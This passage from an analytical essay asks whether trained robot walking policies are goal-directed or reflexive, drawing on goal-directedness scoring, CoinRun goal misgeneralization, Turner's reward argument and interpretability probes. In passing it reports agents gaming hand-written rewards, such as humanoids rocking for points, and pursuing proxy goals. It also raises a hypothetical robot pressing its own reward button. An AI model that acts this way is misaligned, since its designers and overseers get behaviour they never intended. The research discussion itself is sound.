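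They also say that an entirely reactive system, one that runs on fixed responses, can still strongly qualify as an agent in their sense. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well without searching through future moves. A full description of how it responds would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

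Much the same is true of ANYmal. Its network contains about 158,000 adjustable numbers. "Walk in the commanded direction without falling" is a far shorter description of the robot's behavior, but it doesn't predict when each foot will land. Adding the engineers' preferences for lifting the feet clear of the ground, low torque and smooth movement would predict the gait better. A detailed reward function could therefore make the agent description more successful, as long as that description stayed much simpler than the network. In the argument for designed reflexes, the same detail is evidence that the robot has no goal.

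### Scoring a mouse that looks for cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett's idea, but it measures how much better a supposed goal predicts behaviour than chance does. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. It can see where the cheese is and has two actions, left and right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. To calculate the score, one first imagines a range of model mice that differ in how reliably they get the cheese and are otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) With two actions, each model mouse comes down to one number, p, its probability of moving towards the cheese. One then finds the model that best predicts the real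 mouse and compares it with a coin toss. If the real mouse moves towards the cheese with probability q, the score is

MEG = max over p of [q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] − ln(1/2)

The best model has p = q. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the part in brackets is 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.50. Since ln(1/2) is −0.69, the score is 0.19. The same formula gives the scores of other mice:

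| Mouse | q | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always moves right, wherever the cheese is | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always moves right scores zero because the cheese doesn't help predict its moves, even though they are completely predictable. For the same reason, a robot that walked at the same speed whatever the command would score zero on obeying commands. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score because it fails too consistently for the failure to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

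A high score doesn't show whether the mouse is a goal-maximizer or is following a designed reflex that suits its surroundings. One mouse might follow the rule "cheese on the left, go left; cheese on the right, go right", while another predicts where each move leads and picks the one that ends at the cheese. They behave identically here, so both score 0.69.

A high score also doesn't identify the final aim. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of a system's influence on an outcome passes through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, if the mouse's moves affect its chance of eating only by changing where it ends up, its score for reaching that place will be at least as high as its score for eating.

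The score also depends on which outcomes the observer includes. If the outcomes are the policy's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. This is the earlier point that every policy maximizes something. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring effects on the world instead of actions. Even then, a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong effect.

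Easy tasks provide little evidence either way. In another experiment, the best policy for reaching a goal area in a windy grid got a lower score for pursuing its reward as the researchers enlarged the area, because more policies would have done well. The score also depends on how much there is to decide. One choice between two actions can score at most 0.69, while fifty such choices can score almost 35, so the scores of a walking robot and a mouse can't be compared directly. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only on small grids and warn that it may require too much computation for systems with many variables.

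Finally, a score holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Two goals may predict a policy's behaviour equally well during training but predict different behaviour in other conditions.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong outcome

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often missed it and went skilfully on to the end of the level. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a policy keeps its skill in new conditions but directs it at the wrong outcome.

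Placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made the failure less likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to later collect coins from any part of a level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, in which the agent kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward information there, and pursued the coin.

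The third premise of the argument, that training yields a policy that does what the reward terms describe, does not hold in the original experiment. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, but it ran to the wall because the designers had always put the coin there. Their level layout influenced its behaviour in a way they had not intended.

It is less clear that the agent had the goal of reaching the wall. It might have had a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles, which would look the same in these levels. A level with the character starting in the middle and the wall on the left could help distinguish the two. An agent with that goal would go left if it could see the wall, while one with the habit would still run right.

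Not every failure of a robot in new conditions is goal misgeneralization. When van Marum and colleagues pulled on Digit for longer than any shove in its training had lasted, their first policy fell over, so it lost its skill rather than using it to pursue a different goal. The humanoids in the BIRD benchmark that earned high scores for unnatural movements were not misgeneralizing either, because the hand-written reward gave points for those movements.

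A walking robot could misgeneralize if two quantities always agreed in training but later differed. ANYmal's network receives an estimate of the body's velocity, which on the real robot is calculated from the motion sensor and the movement of the legs, while the reward used the true velocity in the simulator. If the feet slipped for long enough to mislead the estimate, the network could match only the estimated velocity to the command. The robot might then keep its balance and step well while hardly moving forward. Engineers vary friction and terrain and add noise to the readings in training, which breaks some of these correlations, as scattering the coins did. When ANYmal's engineers tested it on a wet whiteboard, it kept walking in the commanded direction.

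### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we should expect a policy's goals to differ from its reward. During training, reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. This works even if the agent doesn't represent the reward or have it as a goal.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that result, such as a tendency to grab trash in the middle of the robot's view. The robot might later discover that it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its responses to trash and not any thoughts about the button.

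Turner argues that selecting policies that earn a lot of reward need not produce policies that want reward. First, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but animals did not come to pursue that as their aim. Second, selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. Similarly, the wall in CoinRun always accompanied the coin.

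The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A humanoid that earns points by rocking in place instead of walking does not fit this definition, because once trained it would keep rocking even if an engineer changed the reward formula so that rocking earned nothing.

Commenters disputed how widely this holds. The first comment under the essay agrees that trained policies are probably not purely optimizing anything, but adds that training typically searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a stronger objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is programs that plan ahead by calculating future reward, because the reward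 helps to select each action. In 2023, Turner added a note that restricts the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without planning, and names Proximal Policy Optimization as one of them. That is the standard algorithm for walking robots, so gwern's objection does little to weaken Turner's claim about them.

Part of the disagreement is about which process has the target. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the process that adjusts an agent from the process that selects its actions. If a system stops learning before deployment, only the second process continues. The finished policy may therefore not work to increase reward, even though the training algorithm does. The proposal that "reward is enough" for intelligence concerns what maximizing reward would produce, and doesn't settle what goals the resulting system would have.

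Turner's argument gives good reason to think that a walking policy doesn't pursue its reward, but it doesn't show that the policy is a designed reflex. Turner expects capable agents to pursue other things, such as getting the trash put away. Yet some of the tendencies he describes, such as grabbing trash that appears in the middle of the view, are condition-action rules much like those that Dorigo and Colombetti's robots learned. A robot with enough such rules could keep a room clean without ever comparing the results of its actions. It would behave differently from a robot that pursued a clean room only when something happened that none of its rules covered, such as someone moving the bin behind a closed door.

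## What inspection of trained networks shows

A robot's behaviour doesn't always reveal whether it follows fixed rules or chooses actions by their consequences, as MacDermott and colleagues showed with two mice that had equal scores. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the controller for a prediction of results that helps select the action.

### Walking by weighted sums

Some controllers are so simple that nobody needs instruments to see inside them. A *linear policy* multiplies each sensor reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

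a = Ws + b

Here s is the list of readings, a the list of joint commands, W a table of weights and b a constant for each joint. For a humanoid with 48 inputs and 18 joints, W has 864 entries. Suppose the row for one ankle has a weight of −2 for forward tilt and −0.3 for the speed of tilting. If the body leans by 0.1 radians and is tipping at 0.5 radians per second, these two readings change the ankle command by −0.2 − 0.15 = −0.35. Doubling the lean always doubles the correction for it. The policy has no memory and doesn't predict the effects of its commands, so it is about as close to a reflex as a controller can be. Brooks didn't want explicit goals inside his robots, and a linear policy can't contain one.

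Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies on six standard simulated bodies and compared their scores with published results for neural networks:

| Body | Linear policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 |
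| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 |

The linear scores are for policies with their random variation switched off. With it on they were lower, 5,873 for the humanoid.

The humanoid's score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark gives 5 points for every step without a fall. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) note in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore scores nearly 5,000. They removed this bonus during training and found linear policies that scored over 11,500 with the bonus restored. Their method makes small random changes to the whole table of weights, tries each change in both directions, and shifts the table towards the versions that scored higher. Any comparison of consequences therefore happens during training, between complete tables.

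On some random seeds the humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits are better described as learned reflexes than designed ones, because the designer chose the weighted sum of reward terms but not the gaits themselves.

Even sensing turned out to be unnecessary for simple locomotion. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made each joint follow a sine wave, with one speed for swinging the leg and another for pushing off. The wave generator had about a dozen adjustable numbers and received no feedback from the body. Across five simulated bodies, it did about as well as the learning algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization, though not as well as another, SAC. The waves moved a real, cat-sized quadruped at 0.36 metres per second. A network trained with SAC reached 0.81 in simulation but only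 0.04 on the real robot, because its rapid, jerky commands didn't transfer. Raffin and colleagues had deliberately left out the randomization that engineers normally use to prevent this. Walking forward on flat ground is evidently so easy that success at it isn't evidence of planning.

Good performance is generally weak evidence that a policy predicts the future. In a control problem called the linear quadratic regulator, the best possible policy is linear, and Mania and colleagues' search found a nearly optimal one. A controller can therefore achieve the best possible long-term result without predicting anything while it runs.

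### Harder tasks

The early linear policies were brittle. Rajeswaran and colleagues' walker moved well when it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The neural networks had the same narrow training, so the brittleness came from the benchmark as much as from the weighted sum. When some episodes started with the walker on the ground, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, though its gait was less efficient than a neural network's. A policy that applied fixed random sine functions to the readings before the weighted sum did better than both.

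Linear policies on robots have usually worked alongside hand-written routines. Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020) used one for the four-legged robot Stoch 2 in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*. In simulation, the robot coped with varying slopes and pushes. The policy received the torso's orientation and the slope of the ground and adjusted the path of each foot. Hand-written routines then calculated the joint angles and moved the joints to match.

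A stronger result came in 2026. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained simulated humanoids to do backflips and parkour with the formula

a = Ks + k + â

where â is the set of joint angles in a recorded or prepared motion. A neural network supplies the weights K and the constants k, but its only input is that motion. At any given moment of the backflip, the response to the body's state is a fixed weighted sum. These policies did about as well as ordinary networks and sometimes better, and the method also worked for hopping and arm swings on a real quadruped with an arm.

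However, someone had supplied the motion in advance, including when to jump and where to put the hands. None of these linear policies had to pick footholds from camera images. A plain network is also not always enough. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one controller for many different humanoids, and two kinds of network that use information about how the joints connect clearly outperformed a plain one. The simple-controller result therefore holds for standard gaits and for following a given motion, and nobody appears to have extended it to walking that requires choosing where to go. Even if a task needs a larger network, the learned policy may still be only a more complicated reflex.

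### What can be read from a walking policy

An experimenter has to look for particular information in a neural network. In *probing*, the experimenter freezes the trained network, records its internal activity while the robot moves, and trains a small separate model to estimate a quantity, such as the slope of the ground, from the recordings. If the small model works on new recordings, the information was in the network.

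Lee and colleagues did this with ANYmal, the robot without cameras that lifted its foot higher after catching it on a step. They used a decoder on the frozen network to recover the shape of the terrain and which feet were touching something, and to distinguish a frontal collision from contact with the ground. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) reports a similar result for a humanoid on six kinds of terrain. The activity in the network's last hidden layer formed six clear clusters when plotted in two dimensions, one for each terrain. The robot also moves differently on each terrain, so the clusters may partly reflect its gait.

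Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, give the most detailed figures, for a simulated humanoid that climbs stairs without cameras. They probed the layer just before the output. In the table, 1 means a perfect reading and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

| Quantity | True value | Network's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
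| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Height of the ground at 54 points | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The second column exists because Pan and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct these quantities as well as to earn reward, so the figures don't show what reward alone would have produced. But the last two layers before the output still contained the information, even though the reconstruction training did not directly adjust them.

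The network's slope estimates lag behind events. When the humanoid's foot struck the first stair, the estimate rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. It overshot to more than 0.5 after 0.42 seconds and moved back towards the true value about a second after the collision, once the robot had a foot on the stair.

All of these are mainly estimates of the present. Choosing actions by their consequences requires predicting what each action would do. A driver who notices ice on the road has only estimated the present, and would still have to work out that braking would cause a skid and steering wouldn't. A reflex can use estimates of the present without such predictions, for example by lifting the feet higher whenever the estimated slope is steep.

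Pan and colleagues' network contains some information about the future, because its reconstruction targets were one step, or a fiftieth of a second, ahead. They chained 50 of these predictions together to cover a full second. During steady climbing, the predicted robot kept climbing. Just after the first collision, it collapsed into an unstable pose, although this didn't mean the simulated robot would fall. The chain included only the actions the policy selected, not alternatives to them. The decoder that makes the predictions isn't part of the controller when the robot is operating.

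Probing also can't show that a network uses the information it contains. To test this, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

### An agent that learned to plan

Researchers have done both with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The character can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that was trained by reward and given neither a planner nor a model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers of memory for every square of the board, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

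Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained probes on the network's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the character will next step onto it and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Each probe had only 160 weights, yet it did far better than probes given only the board. The network's memory therefore held information about moves many steps away.

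Being able to predict the next few actions doesn't by itself rule out habit, because a person's habits also make their actions predictable. But the routes read from the network changed as it computed. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and some that ran into an obstacle were replaced by longer ones. When Bush and colleagues made the character stand still for the first five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

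They then altered the routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the character to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Left alone, the agent took the short way. Bush and colleagues added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. This table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route:

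| Layer changed | Long walk | Long walk, random pattern | Long push | Long push, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely, but in every row the meaningful pattern did much better on average. The stored routes therefore help determine the moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes was weaker because it came from watching examples.

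Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled part of that gap by working out some of the calculation in a Sokoban network. Certain connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game, although the network was given no model in training. These connections extend a route square by square. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

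This evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game, rather than from a robot. The board is fully visible, the moves are discrete, and the network's memory has the same layout as the grid. Planning ahead also helps in Sokoban, whereas a walking robot must act every fiftieth of a second and can often recover from a poor step. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

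Still, the result shows that a policy can plan even if its engineers never gave it a planner, which removes one quick argument for calling learned policies reflexes. It also complicates the restriction Turner placed on his essay in 2023, because a training method that does no planning can produce a network that plans.

### Robots that take instructions

Most recent work on the internals of robot controllers examines *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that relatively little such work existed for robotics, and several studies followed in 2026. These studies provide only indirect evidence about reward terms, because the models learn largely by imitating demonstrations.

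Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal activity of the model π0.5 during one task and injected it while the model was being shown the scene for another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the robot reproduced the movement from the first task. On a real arm, the injected task replaced the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. Random injections never did this. The robot seems to replay a stored movement, largely regardless of whether it suits the scene. But a system that plans might do the same if someone overwrote its plan, so the experiment doesn't settle which kind of system π0.5 is.

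Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, split a model's activity into many features and linked them to events in a robot hand's movement. Changing features selected this way altered what the robot did, though how well this worked depended on the model and the location of the change in the network. A feature tied to an event may only indicate that the event is happening. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) applied similar methods to changes in the wording of instructions, which concerns how a model processes an instruction more than how it evaluates the results of following it.

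There is less evidence from inspecting walking policies trained by reward. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) is a case study of one simulated body, the half-cheetah. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a walking robot's network compares the results of different possible steps.

### An experiment on footholds

Such a test could use a robot like Yu and colleagues', which uses a depth camera to cross gaps. The experimenter would place left and right footholds in front of it and copy the simulation just before the step. Making the robot step left in one copy and right in the other would give the true result of both actions, including the one the policy would not have taken. The experimenter would then test whether probes can read both results from the network's activity before the step.

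The probes must detect more than the appearance of the ground. A foothold can fail because it is slippery, because it is too far away, or because the robot is moving too fast to stop on it. The network's representation of a predicted failure of the left step should be similar in all three cases, while an estimate of slipperiness should appear only in the first.

If the probes found such predictions, the experimenter would alter them and leave the camera images and the command alone. Suppose the robot was about to step left:

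| Change inside the network | Choice by consequences | Fixed response to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Left step marked as likely to fail, right step predicted safe | Steps right | Avoids the left |
| Left step marked as likely to fail, right step predicted even worse | Still prefers left to right | Avoids the left |

The second row distinguishes between the accounts, because the response to the left foothold would depend on the prospects of the right one only if the network compared them. If changing the predictions had no effect, the network would contain them but not use them to choose the step. Finding no predictions would be harder to interpret, since they might exist in a form the probes weren't designed to detect.
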